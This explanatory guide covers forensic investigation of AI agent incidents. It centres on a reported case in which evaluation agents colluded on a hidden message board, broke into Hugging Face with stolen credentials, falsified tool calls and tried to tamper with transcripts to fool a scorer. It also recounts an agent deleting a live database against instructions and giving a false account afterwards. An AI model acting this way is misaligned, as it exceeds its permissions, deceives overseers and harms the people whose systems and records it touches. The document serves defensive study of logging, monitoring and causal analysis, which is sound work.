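Hugging Face used language models both to detect the break-in and to investigate it. One system sorted security alerts and flagged the break-in by connecting several of them. Afterwards, according to the company's disclosure, analysis agents went through the full attack log. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, collected traces such as addresses that would help recognise the attacker elsewhere, and separated real damage from decoys.

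Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Its disclosure doesn't include an error rate for the agents, but the time saving is plausible, because one person spending 30 seconds on each action would need about 147 hours to read the log once.

Hugging Face's team first tried leading models hosted by other companies. To analyse an attack, a responder has to submit the attacker's commands and malicious code. The providers' safety filters blocked this material because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from a criminal preparing one. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and ran it on the company's own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

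Wijk and colleagues had the same problem inside OpenAI, where filters against hacking requests hindered their analysis until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. They call this version crucial for their work. They were in the same building as the model's developer and could ask for a version without filters, but most victims of an attack can't.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise warns responders not to assume their tools will work on real attack material. Defenders can also apply for access to restricted models. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable models for hacking-related work only through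 programmes such as Trusted Access for Cyber and Project Glasswing. This may be more practical for a small firm without powerful hardware, but the firm should apply early, and its evidence would still go to an outside company.

Before an incident, a team can test its chosen model by asking it to summarise the log of an old or staged attack. If the model refuses, the team finds out in about ten minutes, while no live investigation depends on the summary.

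### How two investigations became one

The link that OpenAI and Hugging Face made on July 20 rested on three things that appeared in both investigations. Each had a possible innocent explanation:

| Shared evidence | Why it suggests one incident | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Two credentials in the agents' files that Hugging Face had already replaced | Hugging Face had found that its attacker took the same two | Different intruders can steal the same credential, and Hugging Face was also replacing many as a precaution |
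| The address of OpenAI's Artifactory server | An unrelated attacker would have little reason to use it | An attacker could have planted it to mislead investigators |
| The same account at Organization 1 | Both attackers stored material there | Its credential had been exposed in public, so several people could have used it |

OpenAI's wording reflects this difference in strength. OpenAI wrote that the credentials made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident, and that the server address and the account further supported the connection.

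These clues link two organisations' cases but don't show which run did what. To work that out, investigators have to find the same command, at the same corrected time, in both an OpenAI transcript and Hugging Face's log.

The companies might have made the link sooner if Hugging Face's disclosure of July 16, which described the attack in general terms, had listed server addresses or account names that other companies could look for in their own logs. Hugging Face may not have had these details yet, and victims often have good reasons to withhold them while they are still removing an intruder. Two companies can also compare such lists privately. If they compute fingerprints of their entries with the same secret key, they can see which ones match without revealing the rest.

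### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and colleagues worked from the transcripts and a copy of the message board's storage area.

The storage area contained about 20 million files and folders. Agents had begun their messages with "zz" so that they would appear first in reverse alphabetical order, and about 1.2 million entries began this way. Most of these entries were pieces of files, which agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of parts and posted separately. After the pieces were reassembled, there were about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages, so an analyst who had counted raw entries would have overstated the number of messages almost twentyfold.

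That left 18.8 million entries without the "zz". The investigators and an OpenAI researcher examined these and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication, although over 90% seemed to come from attempts to cheat on hacking tasks. That percentage comes from a random sample that GPT-5.6 Sol selected. Drawing the sample with a few lines of ordinary code would be safer, since a model asked to pick at random may pick entries that look interesting.

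The choice of transcripts mattered even more. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. These could show how the attack worked, but they couldn't be used to estimate how many agents stayed out of it, because the search excluded those agents. The investigators raised the problem, and for the third visit OpenAI searched more broadly for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the message board's address. This search produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300.

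To test whether this set was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 is about the right size for this claim, because if 5% of messages had come from agents outside the set, the chance of tracing all 100 would have been about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). Many transcripts had small pieces missing, so they estimated that they could read a little over 90% of the board's activity.

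There was too much text for any team to read unaided. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours for a single transcript and more than 160 working years for the whole set. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, many of which managed other agents. By the third visit, OpenAI had raised the team's limit to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to pass the whole set through the model in about 16 minutes. The team estimates it used roughly $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of a model), which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, including the work on the message board.

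### Checking the models' work

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which gave the investigators a second large body of text to read. They checked what they could by hand, but a snippet of reasoning often made no sense without a lot of context, and they say they had to defer substantially to the agents.

Wijk and colleagues found mistakes in the agents' work. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers expect that other errors remain, and think that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the ones they found.

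The investigators sorted messages partly with fixed text patterns, which put about 93% of the board's entries into categories such as questions, results and pieces of files. Patterns are crude, but they give the same answer every time, and anyone can read the rule. For questions of meaning, the investigators needed a model. It was especially unreliable at separating attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories in their results. This loses some detail, but is much better than publishing a distinction the model couldn't make reliably.

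Definitions also greatly changed the results. One classifier found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%. Both figures are hard to interpret without the exact question the model had to answer.

A useful test of a classifier is whether it finds cases that people already know about. When Wijk and colleagues searched for transcripts in which agents had faked tool calls, the classifier found 96 but missed the agent that had founded the message board, which they knew had faked calls. They therefore treat 96 as a minimum. A team can set up this test by marking some known cases in advance or planting invented ones. If the classifier finds 18 out of 20, the team has a rough idea of how much it misses. The team also has to check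 some of the cases it flags, because a classifier that flags everything would find all 20.

### A model that investigates its own behaviour

About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did most of the analysis. It had cooperated with other agents in activity that it recognised as out of bounds, so it had a conflict of interest when summarising what those agents had done.

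Wijk and colleagues raise this objection and largely accept it. They write that they can't rule out that the model lied or gave a misleading picture, and that reading so many transcripts of agents colluding might have made it more inclined to collude. They noticed no specific lie, but aren't confident that they would have. They defend using a model on the practical ground that they could not have done a similar investigation without one in the time they had.

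The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The second review added very little because both analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

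A model from another developer would have been a better second reader. OpenAI could in principle have run GLM-5.2, for example, on its own machines, so the transcripts wouldn't have had to leave the company. Hugging Face got this independence by luck, because it chose its model before anyone knew whose agents had attacked it. The second model could have classified only a random sample, and people could then have read the passages where the two models disagreed.

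People should also read some passages that both models labeled harmless, because models trained on similar text may miss the same problems. A single transcript could take six weeks to read, so they would have to sample short passages.

Records from outside OpenAI offer the strongest check on omissions, because GPT-5.6 Sol had no way to remove a theft from Hugging Face's log. An investigator could pick 100 successful commands at random from that log and look for each one in the transcripts and then in the model's account of the attack. If a command is in a transcript but not in the account, the model left it out. If it isn't in any transcript, either the set of transcripts is incomplete or a transcript is wrong.

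This would catch missing or invented actions. It would be much less useful for checking the agents' reasons, because the chain of thought exists only in OpenAI's transcripts and Hugging Face has nothing to compare it with. The conclusion that agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer therefore depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading than the list of servers they broke into does, and it should have a lower confidence rating in the timeline.

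## Can the records be trusted?

The online shop's transcript and its database log both show a delete command at 14:02, and because they come from different machines, there is little reason to doubt that record. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had more reason to doubt their transcripts, because some of the agents they were studying had spent days looking for ways to falsify their own. About a hundred of those agents had succeeded in small tests.

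A record can be missing because nobody wrote it or something erased it. Someone may have altered it, either while it was being written or later. A record can also be complete and unaltered but misleading, as when an agent gives a harmful change a harmless title. These faults are worth distinguishing because a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others. For example, a second copy of a log protects against loss, but it will contain any misleading titles that were in the original.

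### Missing records

An unknown share of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read broke off early, and many had small gaps left by container resets. A reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but any messages the agent had posted on the message board since that state remained. An investigator could therefore find a message on the board that no surviving transcript entry accounted for.

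Such gaps usually have harmless causes, but some agents tried to trigger resets deliberately, and a reset could have wiped the evidence that they had cheated. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any agent had succeeded by July 13. They think success is unlikely, because the agents had a long history of failed attempts, but they note that a successful reset might have erased the evidence that it was deliberate. An investigator who finds a gap should check what the agent was doing just before it and whether other runs have gaps at the same time. If fifty containers reset within a minute, the infrastructure is a more likely cause than any one agent.

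Records can also be missing because investigators looked in only one place. The copy of the message board came from a single storage area in Artifactory, but agents also left messages elsewhere in Artifactory and exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the copied area held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate consistent with what they saw but did not check it carefully. Their scans suggest that the other channels carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

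### Do the two reports on falsified transcripts conflict?

The agents had a reason to falsify their transcripts. Under their instructions, they would fail the task if they captured the flag by any route except the intended one. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they concluded that a model would read their transcripts to check. They tried to deceive that model, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' written reasons for tampering always concerned the automatic scorer and never people.

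At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified tool calls. That is the share of transcripts with at least one false call, so the share of calls that are false is far lower. In one transcript, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded reply is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this. But some agents could eventually appear to run one command while running another, so an investigator can't assume that only the recorded replies might be false.

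OpenAI also describes attempts by its models to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This seems to contradict the 7% figure, but OpenAI doesn't say which logs it means, so the two may be consistent.

There were at least two kinds of log. Agents could access some log files inside their own containers and often edited them. These edits did not affect the transcripts that the outside investigators received, because a different mechanism recorded those. If OpenAI meant only the edits to the container files, both reports would be right.

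However, the 96 falsified transcripts are not files from the containers. Wijk and colleagues call them the "real" transcripts, and guess that OpenAI would have used this kind of record if it had run a model to look for cheating. If OpenAI's graders and monitors do read these transcripts, OpenAI's statement is wrong when taken literally, because the transcripts contain the false results.

The statement might be true if read more narrowly. OpenAI had no model grading the transcripts and no monitor on the chain of thought in these evaluations, so a false line in a transcript may not have reached any grader or monitor. That would make the statement true but not very reassuring. OpenAI might also have meant that no agent changed an entry after the system stored it. The outside investigators found no such case either, though they can't rule it out. But a result that was false when logged would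 still mislead a monitor that read it later.

The published reports don't settle which reading is correct. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope of their study. OpenAI's report drew on their investigation, so its writers probably knew about the falsified calls and had some distinction in mind. The statement therefore hasn't been disproved. OpenAI could resolve this by naming the record its graders and monitors read and checking whether the 96 cases appear in it.

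Larger falsifications may also have escaped notice. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had progressed from crude tests to erasing all trace of their tampering, some moderately severe cases would probably have turned up, and none did. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on searches by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already missed at least one known case.

The copy of the message board may also have been altered, because OpenAI made it on July 20 and agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory by July 19. The investigators never saw an agent succeed in editing or deleting a message, and they think it unlikely that agents changed the copy in any important way. But they had no transcripts from July 19, when agents would have had the best opportunity to do so.

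### Logs that an agent cannot quietly change

The simplest safeguard is to write logs where the agent can't reach them, and the July runs were a rough test of this. Agents edited the files inside their containers, but nobody has reported them changing an existing entry in the transcripts stored elsewhere. Separate storage did not keep out false tool results, because the agents had falsified them before they reached the log, so where a system observes an action matters as well as where it stores the record.

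At the shop, the scaffold should send each entry to a log server on another machine, using a password that the agent never receives. The server should be append-only, meaning it accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. Some storage services can lock a file for a fixed period so even an administrator can't remove it. The shop should set the lock to last as long as its retention period, because the lock also prevents it from deleting a customer's details.

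Append-only storage works as long as whoever runs the server enforces it. A hash chain lets other people check whether they did. A hash is a fingerprint like those the shop already uses for its files. In a chain, the logging software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on all earlier entries.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are too laborious to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy rule. To get each new fingerprint, we multiply the previous one by 7, add the number of letters in the new entry and keep the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

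| Entry | Letters | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test fails | 9 | 7 × 0 + 9 = 9 | 09 |
| Delete customers table | 20 | 7 × 9 + 20 = 83 | 83 |
| Report success | 13 | 7 × 83 + 13 = 594 | 94 |

The shop emails the last fingerprint, 94, to its lawyer.

Suppose somebody later changes "Delete" to "Read". The middle entry now has 18 letters, so its fingerprint should be 7 × 9 + 18 = 81, and the last one should be 80 (7 × 81 + 13 = 580). Neither matches what the log contains. An intruder who controls the log can replace the old fingerprints with 81 and 80, which makes the chain look consistent, but the change can still be detected because the lawyer's copy of the last fingerprint is 94.

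The intruder can also delete entries. If he removes the middle entry and recomputes the chain, it ends in 76. If he cuts off the last entry, he doesn't have to recompute anything, because the first two entries form a valid chain ending in 83. In both cases, only the lawyer's copy reveals the change. The shop therefore has to send fingerprints out often. If it sends one only at midnight, an intruder who takes over the log at 14:02 has almost ten hours to rewrite the day's entries.

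The toy rule would miss a change from "Delete" to "Export", since both words have six letters. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

No hash function can detect that a log was wrong from the start. Suppose the agent deletes the table but the log records "Read customers table". The fingerprints are 09, 81 and 80, the lawyer receives 80, and every later check succeeds. If the deletion never reaches the log, the chain has two entries, ends in 76, and is also valid. A matching fingerprint proves only that the log hasn't changed since the shop sent it. The falsified tool calls in July were already false when they entered the transcripts, so a hash chain would have preserved them unchanged.

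A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote an entry, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. On July 13, some of the July agents adopted signatures after one accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 of them posted the public keys others needed to check the signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the board's total. One agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature. At the shop, the log server should hold the secret key, since an agent with the key could sign false entries.

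To detect an entry that was false or missing from the start, an investigator has to compare the log with an independent source. The shop can use the database's own log. It can check whether each command in that log appears in the transcript, as it would with Hugging Face's log. It should also check whether each database command in the transcript appears in the database's log, because a command that appears only in the transcript may never have run.

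The two sources have to be independent. Even an official-looking dashboard will repeat any errors in the transcript if it takes its figures from there. OpenAI and Hugging Face could learn from comparing their evidence on July 20 because each company had collected its own.

### Does the chain of thought show why the agent acted?

A transcript can mislead even when it is complete and unaltered. In July, one agent uploaded a malicious settings file to Hugging Face with the summary "standalone metadata test". An accurate log of the upload would include that summary, so an investigator has to check it against what the file did. The chain of thought is harder to check, because there is usually no other record of the agent's reasons.

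*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an Anthropic study, tested whether models' written reasoning included what had influenced their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. If a model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was there, the hint had probably changed its choice, and a faithful chain of thought would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

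The researchers also trained a model in settings where it earned rewards for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

These results make an omission weak evidence. Suppose the shop's investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a misleading name in the settings file led the agent to take the live database for a test copy. The chain of thought doesn't mention the name. If the agent would mention it a quarter of the time when it mattered, and never when it didn't, the chance falls only to 43%:

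(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43

If the agent had mentioned the name, the investigator would have had a much better reason to blame the name, though a model can also mention things that had no effect.

Anthropic's hints, such as which answer a professor favors, were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. Later in 2025, METR ran a similar experiment with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing, and the models almost always revealed that they had used them. METR's result probably applies better to an agent that plans a break-in over several days, and Anthropic's to one that deletes a table in a single step.

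A model might also leave something out on purpose. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tested whether models could do this on request, for example by solving a problem without using a certain word in their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in under 3% of its chains of thought but in over 60% of its final answers. This suggests a model could shape its final report to the user much more easily than the reasoning before it.

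The July transcripts are consistent with this. Agents worked hard to falsify tool calls but made little effort to disguise their chain of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the content of their reasoning, so the agents may have learned that nobody would grade it. OpenAI also found the agents "highly explicit" about their attempts at deception.

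Using the same transcripts, an analysis agent sorted the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, counting an agent more than once if it had several reasons. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent or were dividing up the work, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely. Even if they are right, the two smaller numbers could be much too low, because an agent may act on another's request without mentioning it. The 97 is harder to dismiss, since so many agents wrote about the scorer without anyone asking them to.

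For the same reason, some reassuring results deserve less confidence. Searches of the transcripts found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people. They also found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to. Agents may have planned to hide from people more often than they wrote about it in the transcripts.

OpenAI has said that monitorability, or how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought, decreased in GPT-6 Astra. An investigator shouldn't assume, then, that a newer model's reasoning will be as plain as it was in July. If she has only the provider's summary of the reasoning, she also has to consider what the summary left out.

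### When an agent explains itself afterwards

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose service builds software from instructions in plain language. By his account, the agent deleted his live database although he had told it not to make any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked and that the data could not be restored. He tried anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from live ones.

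The agent's claim about restoring the data concerned Replit's service, and anyone with access could test it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. An investigator should therefore check any such claim, preferably on a copy, before acting on it.

The claim that the agent panicked is different because it can't be checked by trying something out. When someone asks a language model why it did something, it writes a new answer based on the transcript and the question. It generally has no separate memory of the decision. People often explain a blunder by saying that they panicked, so a model trained on human writing may well give the same explanation whatever caused the deletion. Its answer is best treated as an interpretation of the transcript.

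Such opinions can still be useful. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, found that asking models follow-up questions, and reading the reasoning behind their replies, made misbehaviour easier to detect. The shop could load the transcript into ten fresh copies of the agent, disconnect their tools so they can't do more damage, and ask each one, without suggesting an answer, what led to the command at 14:02. If eight copies mention the settings file and two mention the error message, the engineers have two things to check. Even if all ten agree, the shop still has only one model's opinion, because the copies all run the same model.

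The explanation should go into the timeline at the time somebody asked for it. If the shop entered it at 14:02, a later reader could easily mistake it for the reasoning that came before the command.

### How far each record can stand alone

The ranking below, from most to least reliable, is a judgement about how safely an investigator can rely on each type of record if she has nothing to compare it with.

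| Record | What it can establish alone | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A log kept by another organisation, or on a separate machine that the agents couldn't reach | That a command arrived, when it arrived and what it changed | It may not show which run sent the command |
| 2. The affected service's own log, if the agents had no administrator access | Much the same, for that service | The company's own staff may be able to edit it, and agents may share an account |
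| 3. Tool calls and results in a transcript stored outside the container | What a run probably did, and what the agent received in reply | An entry can be false from the start, and resets leave gaps |
| 4. The chain of thought | What the agent wrote before it acted | It may leave out what influenced the agent |
| 5. Labels the agent wrote, and log files it could edit | Little more than what the agent, or another one, left there | The agent can write whatever suits its task |
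| 6. The agent's explanation after the event | Nothing about the event, though it may suggest what to check | The model may make up a plausible story |

To explain why an agent acted, the chain of thought would come first in this order, because the logs ranked above it contain no reasons, but it still couldn't establish the cause without a test. At the shop, the database log is enough to establish that someone using the engineer's account deleted the customers table at 14:02:05. The transcript connects the deletion to one run.

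A log's place in the ranking also depends on when the agents gained access to the machine that writes it. If they take over that machine, every later entry belongs near the bottom of the table. Earlier entries keep their place only if a copy, or at least a cryptographic hash, had already been stored somewhere the agents could not access.

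## How is the cause of an agent's behaviour established?

The shop's records show which run deleted the customers table, and the transcript contains a line that may explain why. To find out whether it does, the shop has to change something and see whether the agent behaves differently. Investigators can't do this for every line of a long transcript, so they usually start by looking for the step where the run went wrong.

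### Finding the decisive step

Researchers call the search for a failure's cause failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines this task for teams of agents that take turns, so that every step belongs to one agent, and proposes using language models to do it. A mistaken action in a failed run is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would make the run succeed, with everything before it kept the same and the later steps allowed to adjust. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

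At the shop, the agent mistook the database for a test copy at 14:01 and sent the delete command at 14:02. Correcting either step would have saved the table, so under this definition the cause is the earlier step, at 14:01. The settings file can't count as the cause, because no agent wrote it during the run. Anyone who uses this definition will always identify an agent's mistake as the cause, even when it would be better to fix something else.

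Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 teams of agents, to measure how well models find decisive errors. The teams had tried to answer questions that required tools such as a web browser. Three experts divided up the logs and named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each, which took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, so they voted on those and discussed any disagreements until all three agreed.

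The published disagreement rates cover only the uncertain cases, so they don't show how often two experts working alone would choose the same step. The experts worked by reading and discussing the logs. Their labels are careful opinions about what a corrected run would have done, but nobody ran one to check.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model to find the mistake in a log. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent that made the mistake and 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. On the one hand-designed team of agents, whose logs were very long, the best accuracy for naming the step was under 9%.

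Naming the agent responsible for a failure is much easier than naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. In a team of five, a random guess would name the right agent a fifth of the time. The score for naming the agent is irrelevant to the shop because it had only one agent.

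### Better scores and planted errors

Scores have risen since then. The method in *FALAT* (2026) traces which earlier steps each step depended on. Its best version found the exact step in 46.0% of failures by automatically assembled teams and 29.1% of failures by the hand-designed team, and it identified the right agent in 68.0% and 73.0%, respectively. Part of the improvement comes from newer models, since Claude Sonnet 4 without any special method found the step in 38.8% and 18.9% of cases. When FALAT misses the exact step, it usually picks one nearby, which is often good enough for an investigator who will read that part of the transcript anyway.

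FALAT also outperformed AgenTracer, by 8.7 points on the automatically assembled teams and 5.2 on the other. AgenTracer is a small model. Its developers trained it on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). At 27 minutes per label, experts would need over 1,100 hours to label that many by hand. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) argues that most methods need either such labels or a lot of computation, and proposes one that learns from failed runs without labelled steps. Several new methods came out in October 2026, so FALAT's scores may no longer be the best.

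Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, does not rely on experts' opinions. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the benchmark's builders took successful runs, planted an error in each, and kept only the runs that then failed. This gave them 12,326 failed runs, each with a known planted error. The method is a clear improvement because the altered versions were actually run.

But one altered run isn't enough to establish a cause, because agents sometimes fail anyway. Suppose half of the planted errors are fatal, half are harmless, and the agent fails one run in five even without a fatal error. Out of 100 planted errors, 50 fatal ones and 10 harmless ones would end in failure. Unless the builders repeated the runs, they would wrongly label the planted error as the cause in 10 of those 60 failures. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even with planted errors,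 some runs have more than one acceptable answer.

An investigator should therefore treat the output of these methods as possible causes to check. If a method is right three times in ten, a team that copies its first answer into the postmortem will usually blame the wrong step. The benchmarks also contain mostly failed tasks, where it is hard to see what went wrong. In an incident, the harmful command is often easy to find, but it is hard to explain what led to it.

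### Testing a cause by replay

Suppose a shop's customer service agent grants a refund that shop policy forbids. An engineer suspects one sentence in the system prompt, "Make sure every customer leaves happy." She takes the recorded conversation up to the customer's last message, gives it to the same model 100 times, and counts 30 forbidden refunds. Then she deletes the sentence, changes nothing else, runs the test another 100 times, and counts 3.

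The difference is 27 percentage points. To see how much of it could be chance, she calculates the standard error:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100 + 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 17 to 37 points. The sentence almost certainly made forbidden refunds more likely in this conversation, although the exact size of its effect is uncertain. If she had stopped after ten replays of each version, she might have seen three refunds in one version and none in the other. A gap that large would occur about one time in five even if the sentence had no effect.

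A few precautions make the comparison fairer. She should decide beforehand what counts as a failure, such as whether to include a refund that the payment system rejects. She should alternate between the two versions, in case the provider updates the model halfway through. She should also test a third version with a different, harmless sentence of the same length removed, because almost any change to a prompt can shift a model's behaviour a little.

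Changing one thing at a time can still give a false idea of how much each cause matters. Suppose the refund policy is also vaguely worded, and she tries all four combinations:

| Forbidden refunds in 100 replays | Vague policy | Clear policy |
|---|---|---|
| With the suspect sentence | 30 | 4 |
| Without it | 3 | 2 |

Deleting the instruction to please the customer prevents 27 of the 30 refunds, and clarifying the vague policy prevents 26. These numbers add up to more than 30, so she can't divide the blame into shares. Most of the refunds happened only because both conditions were present, much as Richard Cook describes accidents in general. If either condition were enough on its own, removing just one would prevent nothing, and she might wrongly conclude that neither was a cause.

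### Where the replay begins

The result also depends on the point from which the agent starts again. Suppose the shop replays the run that deleted the customers table 100 times from each of three points:

| Replay begins | Runs that delete the table |
|---|---|
| 13:31, when the engineer sets the task | 2 |
| 13:58, after the test fails | 5 |
| 14:01, after the agent calls the database a disposable test copy | 88 |

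The deletion was nearly certain by 14:01, so its cause probably acted between 13:58 and 14:01. The experts who labelled Who&When did not have this kind of evidence.

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether a misleading name in the settings file was to blame. If she corrects the name but starts the replay at 14:01, the agent's context will still contain its own mistaken line, and she may conclude that the name made no difference. She has to start the replay before the agent read the file. To test the mistaken line itself, she would have to edit the agent's chain of thought, which some providers don't allow.

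Rare failures need far more replays. If an agent fails at a true rate of 1 in 1,000 runs, the probability of seeing no failure in n replays is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% only at about 3,000 replays. That figure assumes the engineer knows the true rate, but a single observed failure in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000.

Reproducing a failure doesn't show what caused it. If a failure occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs, an investigator would need about 47,000 replays with a change and another 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the change halves the rate. Starting the replays close to the failure requires far fewer. At the shop, this raises the failure rate from 2% to 88%, but the higher rate applies only to runs that have already reached that point.

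### Why a replay is never quite the same

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the provider supports seeds, saving the seed makes the random choices repeatable. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the randomness, because the software then always picks the most likely token. The experiments in *DeFA* used this setting.

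Even at temperature 0, the hardware can change a model's answer. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions matters. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server often processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of its additions. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and everything after it may then differ. Researchers can reduce this variation by averaging results over several runs, as *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) did with three.

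Running more replays averages out this kind of random variation. Changes outside the model, such as new text on a website or a new version of a package, are more serious because they affect every replay in the same direction. The engineer can supply the replies she saved from the original run, but only until the agent makes a request that it didn't make in that run. After that she needs a simulated service, which may behave differently from the real one.

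Providers also retire models. The shop can then test only the successor, which may no longer have the original fault or may have a worse one. The shop should therefore run its replays within weeks of an incident, while the same version is still available.

Using a safe copy of the database can also spoil the test. The shop wants to know why its agent mistook a live database for a test copy, but in the replay the database really is a test copy. If it contains forty invented customers all called Test User, the agent will be right to call it disposable, and the replay won't explain the original mistake. The copy has to look as much like the live database as possible, including its name, size and the dates of its latest orders.

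The Hugging Face break-in would be extremely hard to replay. Hugging Face has replaced the stolen credentials and locked the agents out, and the model behind most of the attack is unavailable. Each agent was responding to messages from hundreds of others. An investigator could restart one agent from a recorded point with a copy of the message board, but the other agents would no longer answer it. Most of the evidence about what caused the agents' behaviour therefore comes from comparing records.

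### Did impossible tasks cause the break-in?

OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, a model that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents. The best evidence that impossible tasks played a part comes from the message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

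Suppose agents discussed 100 different tasks. Then they discussed 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks, or 47%, and 7 of the other 700, or 1%. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others, and this ratio is the same whatever the real number of discussed tasks was. The difference can't be due to troublesome agents choosing hard tasks, since OpenAI assigned the tasks.

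The link between unsolved tasks and joining the board is still an association, because unsolved tasks differ from the others in more than one way. An agent that can't solve its task keeps going, so it has more time to discover the board than an agent that can finish and stop. OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning-token allowance were more likely to join the board. If the extra time was the cause, a shorter limit might have helped as much as removing the impossible tasks.

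Unsolved tasks are also not the same as impossible ones. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, 71 more than the number no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high or models have been passing some of these tasks by another route. The second is quite possible, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check which route an agent had used.

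The agents' own reasoning supports the link. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." This is useful evidence, but it includes two reasons and doesn't show whether either would have been enough on its own.

A better test would pair a task that models can solve with a second version made impossible by fixing the flaw. Both versions would use the same software and instructions, and fresh agents would get the same amount of time for each. If agents tried to leave the sandbox much more often in the impossible version, impossibility would be a cause. Running some of the agents without a message board would show how much the other agents contributed. OpenAI's report contains no such experiment.

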